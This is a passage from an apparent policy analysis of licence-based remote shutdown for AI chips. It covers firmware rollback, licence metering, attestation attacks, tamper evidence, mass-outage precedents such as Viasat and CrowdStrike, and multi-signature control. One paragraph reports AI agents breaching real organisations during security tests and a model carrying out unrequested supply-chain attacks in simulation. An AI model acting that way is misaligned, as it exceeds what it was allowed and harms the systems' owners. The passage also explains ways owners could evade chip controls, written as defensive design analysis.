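Rollback protection does not block older firmware until the chip's counter is raised, even if newer firmware is already installed. Suppose version 6 introduces the licence check but contains a bug that lets an owner skip it, and version 7 fixes the bug. If the counters on the laboratory's chips are still at 6, the chips will accept either version. Petrie warns that owners could exploit one flawed release indefinitely on chips whose counters have not been raised past it.

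The laboratory could install version 7, send the regulator a truthful attestation report, and reinstall version 6 the same afternoon. To rule this out, the report has to include the counter as well as the firmware version. Even with version 7 installed, the chip can go back to version 6 until its counter reaches 7. Petrie recommends including the counter, but says today's reports may not contain it and the chipmaker might have to add it.

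### The record of used licences

A chip also has to remember how much of its licence it has used. O'Gara and colleagues note that flash memory is slow and wears out, so a chip can't save a fast-changing count at every step. If it saved the count once an hour, an owner could cut the power just before each save, and most of that hour's use would go uncounted. The chip could round the count up at every restart, but then an honest owner would lose up to an hour of allowance after each power failure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a small capacitor that stores enough energy to save the exact count when the power goes off.

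Under Petrie's harsher rule, a chip loses the rest of its licence at every restart. This stops owners from using the same allowance twice, but it also gives a hacker an easy way to stop honest owners' chips. Suppose each of the laboratory's chips is running on licence 12 and has licence 13 in reserve. If an intruder in the management controller restarts the server, the chips lose what remains of licence 12 and begin licence 13. A second restart leaves them without a licence. The regulator could issue replacements, but each one would use up another of the chip's limited number of fuses.

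Carrying the unused allowance through a restart would remove most of this danger, but Petrie says that doing so safely requires rewritable memory that nobody outside the chip can alter. His defence against false meter readings is for the chip to discard its remaining allowance whenever two meters disagree, so a faulty meter can also stop an honest owner's work.

### Going back after a bad update

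Suppose firmware release 26.07.2 corrupts the laboratory's weather forecasts. The quickest repair would be to reinstall 26.03.2, which worked. But if the update has already raised the counter that keeps owners from returning to unrestricted firmware, the chips will reject the older release. The laboratory would then have eight chips that run only faulty firmware, even though nobody had attacked them.

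NVIDIA could re-sign the code from 26.03.2 under a higher number. This would work only while NVIDIA still supported the chip, and the laboratory would have to wait while NVIDIA investigated. If 26.03.2 also contained a security hole, NVIDIA would have to fix the hole before re-releasing the code.

A chipmaker can make such cases rarer by numbering security versions separately from ordinary releases. It would raise the security number only after fixing a serious vulnerability, and owners could move freely between releases with the same number. It could also allow a trial period, say two weeks, before the counter rises.

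For most updates, a trial would pose little risk to the regulator. If the laboratory went back to the previous release, its chips would still need licences, and the regulator could stop issuing them after the two weeks. But the release before the first licence check needs no licences, so an owner who went back to it during the trial would never need the regulator again. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the counter when they first install the licensing firmware. Honest owners would most want a trial for this update, because the licence check can stop their chips and nobody has yet used it on a large scale.

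Policy files have version numbers too. A thief with the regulator's key could sign a policy with the highest number a chip can store, and the chip would then reject every genuine policy as too old. The specification of The Update Framework, described earlier, calls this a fast-forward attack. A chip could limit the damage by refusing large jumps in the version number, which would give the regulator time to replace the stolen key.

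### Recovery, Caliptra and OpenTitan

The 2018 *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) address attacks on firmware that could leave a machine unable to start. Under the guidelines, a device should protect its firmware by accepting only authentic updates, detect any corruption, and recover by restoring a good copy.

If a hacker damaged an H100's firmware, secure boot would refuse to run it, and the chip would be unusable until the firmware was restored. A protected backup copy would allow this, provided that it is the right version. If the backup predates the licence check and the counter applies to backups, the chip will reject it. If the counter doesn't apply to backups, the laboratory could damage its firmware on purpose to get back an unrestricted chip. The chipmaker can avoid both problems by updating the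 backup first, checking that it starts, and only then raising the counter.

Two open designs show how a root of trust, the part of a chip that all its other checks depend on, can support recovery. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find flaws in such designs, describes both. Version 2.0 of Caliptra, the security block introduced earlier, adds a control unit whose permanent code opens a recovery interface, so a chip can receive new firmware even if its rewritable firmware no longer works.

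OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate security microcontroller that divides control between its maker and its owner. Permanent code checks the first piece of rewritable firmware against the maker's keys. That firmware then checks the owner's firmware and limits its access to sensitive parts of the device. The owner's firmware can send the first firmware a request to start a different copy next time, change the minimum firmware version, or transfer the device to a new owner.

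OpenTitan lets a laboratory run its own firmware while the maker's firmware guards the most sensitive functions, which suits a laboratory worried about hackers. A regulator that distrusts the laboratory would have to put the licence check in the maker's firmware, because the laboratory could leave it out of its own. The maker would then also control any repair to the check.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for their guarantee processor because outsiders can inspect the designs. Attackers can inspect them too, and AI agents like those in *Mjolnir* could make it easier for everyone to find flaws. A chipmaker can at least look for flaws before manufacture, which matters most for the permanent code because nobody can patch it afterwards.

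### Attestation when the owner holds the machine

A regulator who can't visit the laboratory has to rely on attestation. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the protected areas of processors that produce part of this evidence. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail, published in October, worked on the newer DDR5. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The attack can also expose attestation keys.

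The attestation keys matter for NVIDIA's chips because a customer who wants a protected GPU must also trust the processor beside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on NVIDIA's newer chips, the customer checks signed reports from both the Intel processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if the evidence is valid. On servers with several GPUs, the system also encrypts the links between them. Someone who can forge the processor's report can claim that a job is running in a protected area when it isn't. The TEE.fail attack broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation in this way.

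Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access. Intel took the same position on *TEE.fail* (2025) as it had on the earlier attacks. That position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its buildings and mainly fears hackers. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these protected areas are supposed to withstand. He is right in the case of a use policy, because the laboratory that the policy restricts has the server in its own building.

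The published accounts don't describe anyone extracting the GPU's own key, so a report signed by the GPU alone, giving its firmware version and counter, should still be reliable. A claim about which program ran on the whole server is much weaker because it also depends on the processor's report. Even the GPU's report may not be secure against a determined owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

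### Making tampering visible or costly

O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for hardware that no relevant attacker could alter with the skills and money available. They don't claim that AI chips can reach this standard, and they note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to study and edit chips are getting cheaper. Samar Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues instead for tamper evidence, which would let an inspector tell afterwards if an owner had altered a chip.

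Ansari expects commercial owners to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Better-funded groups could measure a chip's power use to learn its secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. He doubts that Petrie's small off-switch circuits have enough room for defences against these attacks. A state could edit circuits directly, but repeating this on thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it would affect every chip produced.

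Tamper evidence works well against large-scale cheating. If an owner has altered a fraction f of its chips and an inspector examines n at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 100 of 10,000 chips were altered, the inspector would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. If half were altered, examining five would give a 97% chance. These figures hold only if tampering always leaves a visible mark and the owner lets the inspector in. Random inspection doesn't help with smuggled chips, because the inspector doesn't know where they are.

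A chip that responds to tampering automatically, as in FlexHEG, doesn't need an inspector. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms would be troublesome in a large cluster. If each chip gave one false alarm every 100 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year. If each false alarm destroyed a chip, and chips cost an assumed $30,000 each, the owner would lose about $3 million a year.

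Some protections would also make repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip's components could check one another's identities and refuse to work in new combinations. This would hinder workshops that rebuild chips for forbidden uses, but it would also stop an honest owner from fitting a spare part without the maker's approval. Erasing only the keys would be a gentler response to an alarm because the maker could restore them, but the maker would have to decide each time whether the alarm was an accident or a failed attempt to escape the policy.

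## What a wrongful or accidental mass shutdown would do

False alarms from tamper sensors would destroy chips one at a time, and an operator could budget for the losses, but a faulty policy or a broken licence service could stop every chip that depends on it within hours or days. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, which Sastry and colleagues cite, described the same danger for electricity meters. There are no cases involving AI chips to study, so the evidence has to come from other equipment. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

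### Electricity meters with a remote off switch

In 2010 Britain was planning to replace 47 million meters with smart meters. Energy companies wanted a remote off switch in each one so that they could move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment without a court order or a home visit. The government planned to send all messages to the meters through one central facility, called the head-end.

In Anderson and Fuloria's "nightmare scenario", an attacker takes over the head-end and tells every meter to cut the supply. The attacker then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so the energy companies can't switch them back on. Millions of homes lose power for days or weeks. Some people die of cold or because medical equipment fails, and others electrocute themselves while wiring around their meters. Replacing the meters takes years and, at the £350 per meter estimated in Anderson and Fuloria's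 *On the security economics of electricity metering*, would cost more than £16 billion. A thief could lock out a chip regulator in a similar way with the fast-forward attack described earlier, by sending a shutdown policy with the highest possible version number.

Anderson and Fuloria thought the attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, environmental activists, a criminal demanding a ransom or a disgruntled former employee. AI agents now belong on that list, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that a leading model sometimes carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulation. These cases don't show that an agent could steal a well-guarded signing key, but a licence server or a management controller is a much easier target.

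A mistake could do as much damage as any of these attackers. Anderson and Fuloria point out that technicians can repair 100 routers in a few hours after a bad software update, but the same fault in 8 million meters would be a catastrophe.

If data centres share a shutdown mechanism, one failure can stop them all at once. Suppose ten data centres each stop on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten stop on a given day is (1/1,000)^10, or 10^-30, which is effectively zero. Now suppose all ten depend on one licence service, whose failures stop them on one day in 1,000. Each data centre loses no more time than before, but all ten stop together about once every three years. Customers who would normally rent chips from a competitor during an outage then have no working competitor to rent from.

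Much of Anderson and Fuloria's paper is about how to turn the meters back on. They first consider giving each meter the keys of all six British energy companies, so that customers of a company that lost its key could move to another. But a thief with any one of the six keys could then take over every company's meters. They therefore suggest requiring two companies, or one company and the regulator, to act together. They also suggest a backup key that the owner keeps offline in a vault and uses to override a stolen key.

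A backup key would suit AI chips well, especially under Petrie's security-block design, where losing the only signing key would permanently stop the chips. The manufacturer would have to build the matching public key into the chips before selling them.

Variety in hardware and software also limits the damage. Three makes of meter running software from six companies give eighteen combinations, and Anderson and Fuloria thought a single error might affect only some of them. But very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a fault in one company's firmware could affect a large share of the world's supply. A regulator that required the same licensing code on every make of chip would remove even this limited variety.

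### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network in Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that operators use to manage modems. From there, the attacker sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Large numbers dropped off the network over about 45 minutes.

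Viasat found no evidence that the attacker had altered firmware or used the normal update process. Signed firmware offers little protection against this kind of attack, because the modems allowed the management system to overwrite their memory. An AI chip would have the same weakness if its management controller could erase its stored licences, even if the chip checked signatures on firmware and policies.

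Viasat's engineers worked out within 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory, according to DEF CON's talk summary *Defending KA-SAT*. Attacks on the network continued for many weeks. The modems were not physically damaged, and a factory reset could fully restore them. Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March, because a new modem was the quickest way to get many customers back online.

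The attack also cut off the German company Enercon's remote monitoring and control of 5,800 of its wind turbines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) puts their total capacity at 11 gigawatts. The turbines were fail-open, in the sense used earlier, because they switched to automatic mode and kept generating.

Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 618 wind farms were still cut off on 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack. By 19 April Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Enercon's technicians had to replace hardware at the wind farms, many of which had no backup connection. If the turbines had needed a weekly licence delivered by satellite, they would have stopped within about a week, and many would have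 stood idle for a month.

A data centre should recover faster than scattered homes and wind farms, because it has technicians on site and usually more than one network connection. But replacing its equipment would be much harder. Viasat shipped 30,000 modems in five weeks, while a chipmaker is unlikely to have 30,000 spare H100s.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows, and regularly sends it small data files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. At 04:09 UTC it released a file that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports a Microsoft estimate that the file had affected 8.5 million devices by then. This was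 less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file that was defined with 21 inputs, although Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything for the 21st input, so Falcon never looked it up. One of the new rules required a particular value. Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows. The tool that checked files before release missed the problem because it was also built for 21 values.

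The file was genuine, so a signature check would not have stopped it. It contained only data, like the laboratory's policy version 8, but it triggered a bug in the code that read it. The bug had been on customers' machines for more than four months, and several earlier files had worked normally.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but someone had to repair each crashed machine by hand. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crashes. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

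The CrowdStrike outage grounded thousands of flights and disrupted banks, laboratories and emergency services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured its reach in American health care by checking whether hospitals' internet services responded. The study detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 disrupted services it examined, 239 dealt directly with patients. Most outages ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

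The researchers measured hospitals from outside and could not confirm what staff were able to do, so some of these disruptions may have had little effect. Others may have had unrelated causes. But failures of one kind of connection to patient records rose from about 6 a day to 128 on the day of the update, so coincidence is unlikely to explain most of them.

The CrowdStrike outage is a closer parallel to a use policy than the Viasat attack is. Data-centre operators can often restart and repair servers through their management controllers, which would make recovery quicker than it was for an office full of crashed PCs. But the outage only affected customers who had chosen CrowdStrike's product, which most Windows users hadn't, while a compulsory policy would go to every chip that the law covered.

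If policy version 8 stopped the laboratory's chips by mistake, the regulator would have to sign a corrected version 9, because rollback protection prevents chips from reinstalling an earlier version. The chips could install version 9 only if their firmware still worked. If version 8 crashed the firmware at every start, a technician would have to use a recovery interface like Caliptra's, assuming the chips had one.

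### What a one-day halt would cost

If a mistake shut down a data centre with 100,000 AI chips for 24 hours, the centre would lose 2.4 million chip-hours. One way to value them is by rental price. In November 2026, the cloud company Nebius listed H100s at $4.50 an hour without a long-term contract (*AI Cloud pricing*). At that price, the lost chip-hours would be worth $10.8 million.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a second set of prices for late November but doesn't explain how they were calculated. B200s and B300s are newer NVIDIA chips.

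| Chip | Nebius price per hour | Loss in one day | EconoTimes price per hour | Loss in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | $10.8 million | $2.95 | $7.1 million |
| H200 | $5.40 | $13.0 million | $6.88 | $16.5 million |
| B200 | $8.50 | $20.4 million | $9.52 | $22.8 million |
| B300 | $9.50 | $22.8 million | $10.85 | $26.0 million |

Prices can also change quickly. Nebius charged $3.85 for an H100 until the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, the loss would have been $9.2 million.

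Customers who rent thousands of chips for months pay less than the list price, so $10.8 million may be too high for the data centre's own loss. The figure leaves out the cost of repeating unsaved work, but this is small if jobs save their progress often. With hourly saves, each chip would lose half an hour of work on average, worth $225,000 across the site. The larger omission is the harm to customers. A company whose product runs on these chips can lose far more in a day than it pays in rent. If every data centre stopped at once, those customers couldn't rent replacements at $4.50 an hour, or perhaps at any price. Multiplying $10.8 million by the number of data centres would therefore understate the damage.

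A slow repair would cost more. The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers like the laboratory's. If each server took a technician 15 minutes to recover and 20 technicians were working around the clock, the job would take about 6.5 days. The average chip would be idle for half that time, and the lost rent would be about $35 million.

These loss figures apply only if the chips work again afterwards. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), an article by a company that rents out GPUs, puts the purchase price of an H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. Replacing 100,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, not including the servers around them. At $30,000 each, the replacements would cost about 280 times the rent lost in one day. The owner would also lose $972 million in rent if they took 90 days to arrive.

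Permanent failures can account for most of the cost even if few chips fail. Losing 360 of 100,000 chips (0.36%) costs as much as halting all of them for a day. Designers should therefore be much more reluctant to let a remote message blow fuses or destroy keys than to let it pause a chip. FlexHEG's self-destruct mechanism responds to physical tampering, and it would be safer if no policy or firmware update could trigger it.

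### Where an interruption could endanger people

Stopping a training run is expensive but rarely dangerous, because the developer can resume from saved work. A shutdown is more dangerous when people rely on a model's answers in real time.

Tully and colleagues found disruptions to services including fetal monitoring, heart monitoring, medical imaging and the records that ambulance crews send ahead to hospitals. These weren't necessarily AI systems, but a hospital that used rented H100s to pick out likely strokes from brain scans would lose that service if the chips stopped. Doctors could still read the scans themselves, though urgent cases might wait longer. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for working without their computers, and that working without them makes medical errors more likely.

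Emergency call centres, electricity grids, self-driving vehicles and defences against hackers could face similar problems if they came to depend on AI in data centres. The harm would also depend on timing, and an attacker could choose the most damaging day. If the laboratory's H100s produced storm warnings, losing the chips for a day in calm weather would do little harm, but losing them as a hurricane approached could lead to deaths.

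Enercon's turbines stayed safe because they could regulate themselves and grid operators had a separate way to control them. A hospital could likewise keep a small backup computer that runs a simpler model under a different licensing system or none. A backup costs money, and many organisations may not know that a supplier's product depends on licensed chips until the product stops working.

### Limiting the damage

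After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its data files in stages, as it already did with its software. Each file now goes to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had been 1% of the affected machines and the company had still needed 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The same precaution makes sense for policy files, even when they change only a number.

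Staged release gives rule-breakers in the last group extra time under the old policy. With three groups updated two days apart, they get four extra days. Staged release also misses faults that appear only after the last group has updated, such as a date error that stops every chip on 1 January. It doesn't help when a licence service fails, because that failure doesn't come from an update the regulator released. Spreading out renewals or making them earlier can help in that case, as the earlier licence-length calculation showed.

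A waiting period would let owners object before a restriction takes effect. Anderson and Fuloria propose that meters give customers about fourteen days' notice of a switch to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before anyone lost power. They recognise that an attacker could try to avoid the delay, for example by raising the price of electricity so steeply that customers' credit ran out, which would have the same effect as switching off their meters. A waiting period for use policy updates would likewise have to cover any update that cut the limit on computation to zero.

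A large AI developer could do a lot of computation in two weeks. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would perform almost 5 × 10^24 operations in that time, about half of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and 100,000 could pass the threshold in three days. The regulator could have a faster procedure for emergencies, but a thief who controlled that procedure could use it too. Requiring more signatures for an immediate order than for a delayed one would reduce this risk.

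Anderson and Fuloria also prefer price rises to compulsory power cuts when electricity is short. A household facing a tenfold price for two hours would switch to its batteries, but could still use the grid if the batteries failed. Slowing AI chips instead of stopping them would similarly leave owners some capacity for urgent work. But even at 10% speed, 100,000 chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month. A slowdown severe enough to prevent this might make a hospital's service too slow to use.

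Another option is to limit how many chips the regulator can stop in a day. Anderson and Fuloria suggest something similar for meters: the regulator's key would sit inside equipment that lets only a few thousand customers change supplier per day. If a signing device allowed stop orders for 5,000 AI chips a day, an intruder who used it for one day could stop chips whose computing is worth $540,000 a day at the Nebius price. The regulator would need 20 days to stop every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre. But the first 5,000 orders could stall a training run that used all the chips, at least until its operator reconfigured the run to use the rest. This would help the regulator in an emergency, but it would also let an attacker do more damage than the limit suggests.

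The limit fails if a thief copies the key out of the device. It also doesn't help with expiring licences, because those chips stop when nobody signs a renewal. A second organisation could renew licences automatically unless the regulator sent it a signed refusal, and accept only a limited number of refusals a day. But someone who took over that organisation's systems could keep smuggled chips running by ignoring the refusals.

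A regulator could protect uses where a shutdown would be most dangerous, such as hospital care, by giving those chips longer licences or exempting them from automatic shutdowns. A chip can't distinguish a brain scan from other data, so the exemption would have to apply to particular chips, which their owner could sell or rent to someone else. If 1% of a million chips were exempt, a developer could gather as many as 10,000 of them. Allowing exempt chips to communicate quickly only within small groups would make them much less useful for large-scale training. Hospitals that rent computing would need their cloud company to reserve particular servers for them, which would be less flexible and probably more expensive.

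A local override would let someone on site restart the machine. Prepayment electricity meters often have a limited override, a red "reserve tank" button that supplies about 20 extra kilowatt-hours when the credit runs out. Anderson and Fuloria reject a general emergency "on" switch because people would use it to avoid paying for electricity. A permanent override on AI chips would likewise make the licence pointless.

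A one-time reserve of three days' operation per chip would be less harmful. It would cover a short failure of the licence service, and a smuggler could use it only once. But three days on 100,000 chips is enough for a training run of 10^25 operations, so a developer whom the regulator had ordered to stop could use every chip's reserve to finish the run. The reserve could be restricted to small groups of chips, which would let a hospital keep using AI to read scans without supporting such a large run. It would not help with a fault like CrowdStrike's, because a chip whose firmware crashes at start-up can't use its reserve.

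## Who holds control and how it could be divided

With a reserve of running time, the laboratory can control its own chips for a few days. After that, someone else has to sign a licence. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, points out that the value of such a licence depends on who decides whether to renew it and on what evidence.

Five kinds of organisation could hold the key. The last column is partly guesswork, because nobody has yet run such a scheme for AI chips.

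| Holder | What it knows best | Main incentive | Legal basis for a shutdown | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Chip identities, firmware, first buyers | Keeping large customers | Sales contract or government order | Punishing customers who use rival products or repairers |
| National regulator | Export applications, intelligence on smugglers | Avoiding blame, serving its government | Statute | Using shutdowns as sanctions or against critics |
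| Group of states | Its members' pooled intelligence | Restraining rivals | Treaty and each member's own law | Withholding renewals to win concessions |
| Cloud provider | Customers, payments, usage | Keeping paying customers | Terms of service | Cutting off competitors |
| Owner | What its chips are computing | Keeping them running | Ownership | Approving its own forbidden work |

### What each holder knows and wants

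The chipmaker has better sales records than the government. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over possible export violations. As part of the investigation, the department asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA also has a tool that checks the identity and location of more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

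Despite these records, Petrie would keep licence decisions away from chipmakers, who might fear the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Chipmakers also have a financial conflict of interest. If a customer plans to buy another 10,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, refusing its licences puts a $300 million sale at risk, while most of the harm from wrongly granting them would fall on other people. Conversely, a chipmaker that faced criminal penalties for approving a smuggler might refuse any small foreign customer that looked slightly suspicious.

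A chipmaker that only distributed licences, as Petrie suggests, couldn't approve anyone by mistake, but it could still delay a licence until the customer's chips stopped working. The regulator could prevent this by also emailing the licence to the owner. Sending extra copies carries little risk because each licence works on only one chip.

A national regulator can have legal powers that no company has, but a legislature has to grant them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. NVIDIA supports legislation that would give the remote-access rules explicit authority, which suggests that the current authority is open to challenge. Remotely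 shutting down a chip that a Brazilian company already owns would go further than refusing to export one to that company.

*The Law of Stop* explains that a regulator may order a private party to use a control that the party is legally required to maintain. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required AI developers and some operators of computing clusters to maintain ways of shutting down. It did not expressly require anything inside the processors, so even that bill would not have given a regulator the licences described here.

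Expiring licences would also force a regulator to act on incomplete evidence. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024, and NVIDIA had put the company on its "no sell" list by June 2025. If Megaspeed's chips had needed weekly licences, the department would have had to decide every week whether to shut them down, which would have punished the company without proof, or let a possible smuggler stay in business.

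A group of states could share this decision through a central authority. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority approve or deny renewals based on current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. "Current risk levels" is a very broad ground for refusal. Members could honestly disagree about the risk, and one could cite it to oppose a renewal over what is really a trade dispute.

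Cloud providers would do the least damage with the power to shut down chips, because on their own machines they can suspend one account without stopping other customers, such as a hospital using the next server. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI services that compete with their customers' services, so a provider could cut off a competitor and call it a safety measure.

The laboratory could usefully hold an additional key, though it can't be trusted to enforce a limit on itself. O'Gara and colleagues note that licensing could rest on corporate policy as well as national regulation, and that it would reduce the value of stolen chips. If each H100 required one licence from the regulator and another from the laboratory, a thief who took the server and obtained a forged regulator's licence still couldn't run it. The laboratory would have to protect its key, because losing it would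 stop the chips just as refusing a licence would.

### Why other countries would object

If a foreign government buys American chips with a remote shutdown mechanism, the United States gains power over computers that the buyer has paid for. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Castro argues that even close allies might find this hard to accept. He compares their position to American fears that China could remotely disable connected vehicles on US roads and cranes in US ports. He says American politicians would be outraged if other governments put such controls in products used in the United States, so they should expect the same reaction abroad.

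Castro's comparison is persuasive, but he does not cite an allied government or a buyer that has refused such a chip. Lennart Heim similarly predicted in 2024 that a remote off-switch could significantly deter even allied nations from using governed chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models.

Weekly licences would make allies more dependent on the United States, which can already block future chip sales. A country cut off from new sales can still use the chips it has. But if those chips needed weekly licences and the country had no spare licences, a political quarrel could stop all of them within seven days.

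Whether a buyer accepts this depends on what else it can buy. Petrie suggests that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A company that can't legally buy an ordinary H100 may prefer a licensed one to none. An ally that can already buy ordinary H100s would gain only some protection against theft, and would have a good reason to look for another supplier. Castro expects the mechanisms to raise costs and make American chips less competitive, which would give such an ally more reason to switch.

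*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that no country acting alone should be able to slow chips, restrict their location or revoke licences. It also calls for open technical standards, because a mechanism owned by one vendor or one country would create the dependence that buyers fear.

### Licences that need several signatures

A chip could require signatures from at least k of n independent organisations before accepting a licence. Petrie, for example, suggests requiring two-thirds of the regulators to sign, and he mentions approval by several independent entities again in his 2025 paper on security blocks.

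Because the licences expire, signers can also disable a chip by refusing to sign its next licence. If a licence needs signatures from k of the n signers, any k signers can enable the chip, and any n − k + 1 can disable it because at most k − 1 signers then remain. With five signers and k = 3, it takes three signers either to keep the laboratory running or to stop it. With k = 5, any one signer can stop it.

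Suppose that each of the five has a 5% chance of being captured or absent when a licence comes up for renewal. A signer is captured if someone else controls its decision, perhaps through bribery, political pressure or a hacked computer. It is absent if it can't sign at all. If captured signers refuse, and failures are independent, the probability of a wrongful shutdown is the chance that at least n − k + 1 signers fail:

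P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from n − k + 1 to n

Here p is 0.05, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. For k = 1, all five signers have to fail, which has a probability of 0.05^5, or about 0.00003%. For k = 5, at least one has to fail, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. For k = 3, at least three have to fail. There are ten possible groups of exactly three failing signers, so the probability of exactly three failures is 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2, or 0.113%. Adding the cases where four or five fail brings the total to 0.12%.

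A captured signer might instead approve a smuggler's chips. The smuggler needs k signatures, so the probabilities for wrongful permission are the same ones in reverse order:

| Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that stop a chip | Wrongful shutdown | Wrongful permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |

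The last column somewhat overstates the risk of wrongful permission, because an absent signer can't approve anything. If absence accounted for half of the 5%, the risk at k = 1 would fall from 23% to 12%.

The best k, the number of authorised parties who must agree to unlock a chip, depends on which mistake would do more harm. Nuclear weapon locks require more than one authorised person, similar to a high k, because a weapon that wrongly stays locked is much less dangerous than one that wrongly opens. A data centre that reads brain scans needs a low k, because wrongly locking its chips would do more harm than wrongly unlocking them. For chips used in both hospitals and large training runs, k = 3 looks like a reasonable compromise, but a regulator could set different thresholds for different groups of chips.

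These probabilities are for one renewal, and weekly licences need 52 a year. If failures were also independent from week to week, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be about 6% for k = 3. With k = 5, one would be almost certain. Renewing early would keep many brief absences from causing a shutdown, since the signers would have several days to try again. It would not help much against capture, which could last for months.

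The more serious weakness is the assumption that the signers fail independently. Suppose all five are agencies of one government, and there is a 1% chance that its leader orders them all to refuse. At k = 3, the risk of wrongful shutdown rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. At k = 1, it rises more than 30,000-fold, from 0.00003% to 1%. Adding a sixth agency would barely reduce the risk.

Private companies may not be independent of the government either. A single American law could bind a US regulator, NVIDIA and an American cloud provider, even if each signed separately. Signers in different countries are harder to coerce together. They would also need different computer systems, because one bug could stop five governments from signing if they all used the same software.

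### One major state's signature is enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest setting k to 1 for operating licences on FlexHEG devices. A chip would run with a licence from any one of a set of major states, so disabling it would require all of them to agree. If the signers were the United States, China and the European Union, the United States alone could not stop a Brazilian laboratory's chips, because the laboratory could ask China or the European Union for a licence.

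This largely answers Castro's objection, but it makes the licences useless for some of the purposes Petrie had in 2024. If smugglers took H100s to China, the Chinese government could license the chips. The rule would still work against a criminal gang or terrorist group that no major state wanted to help.

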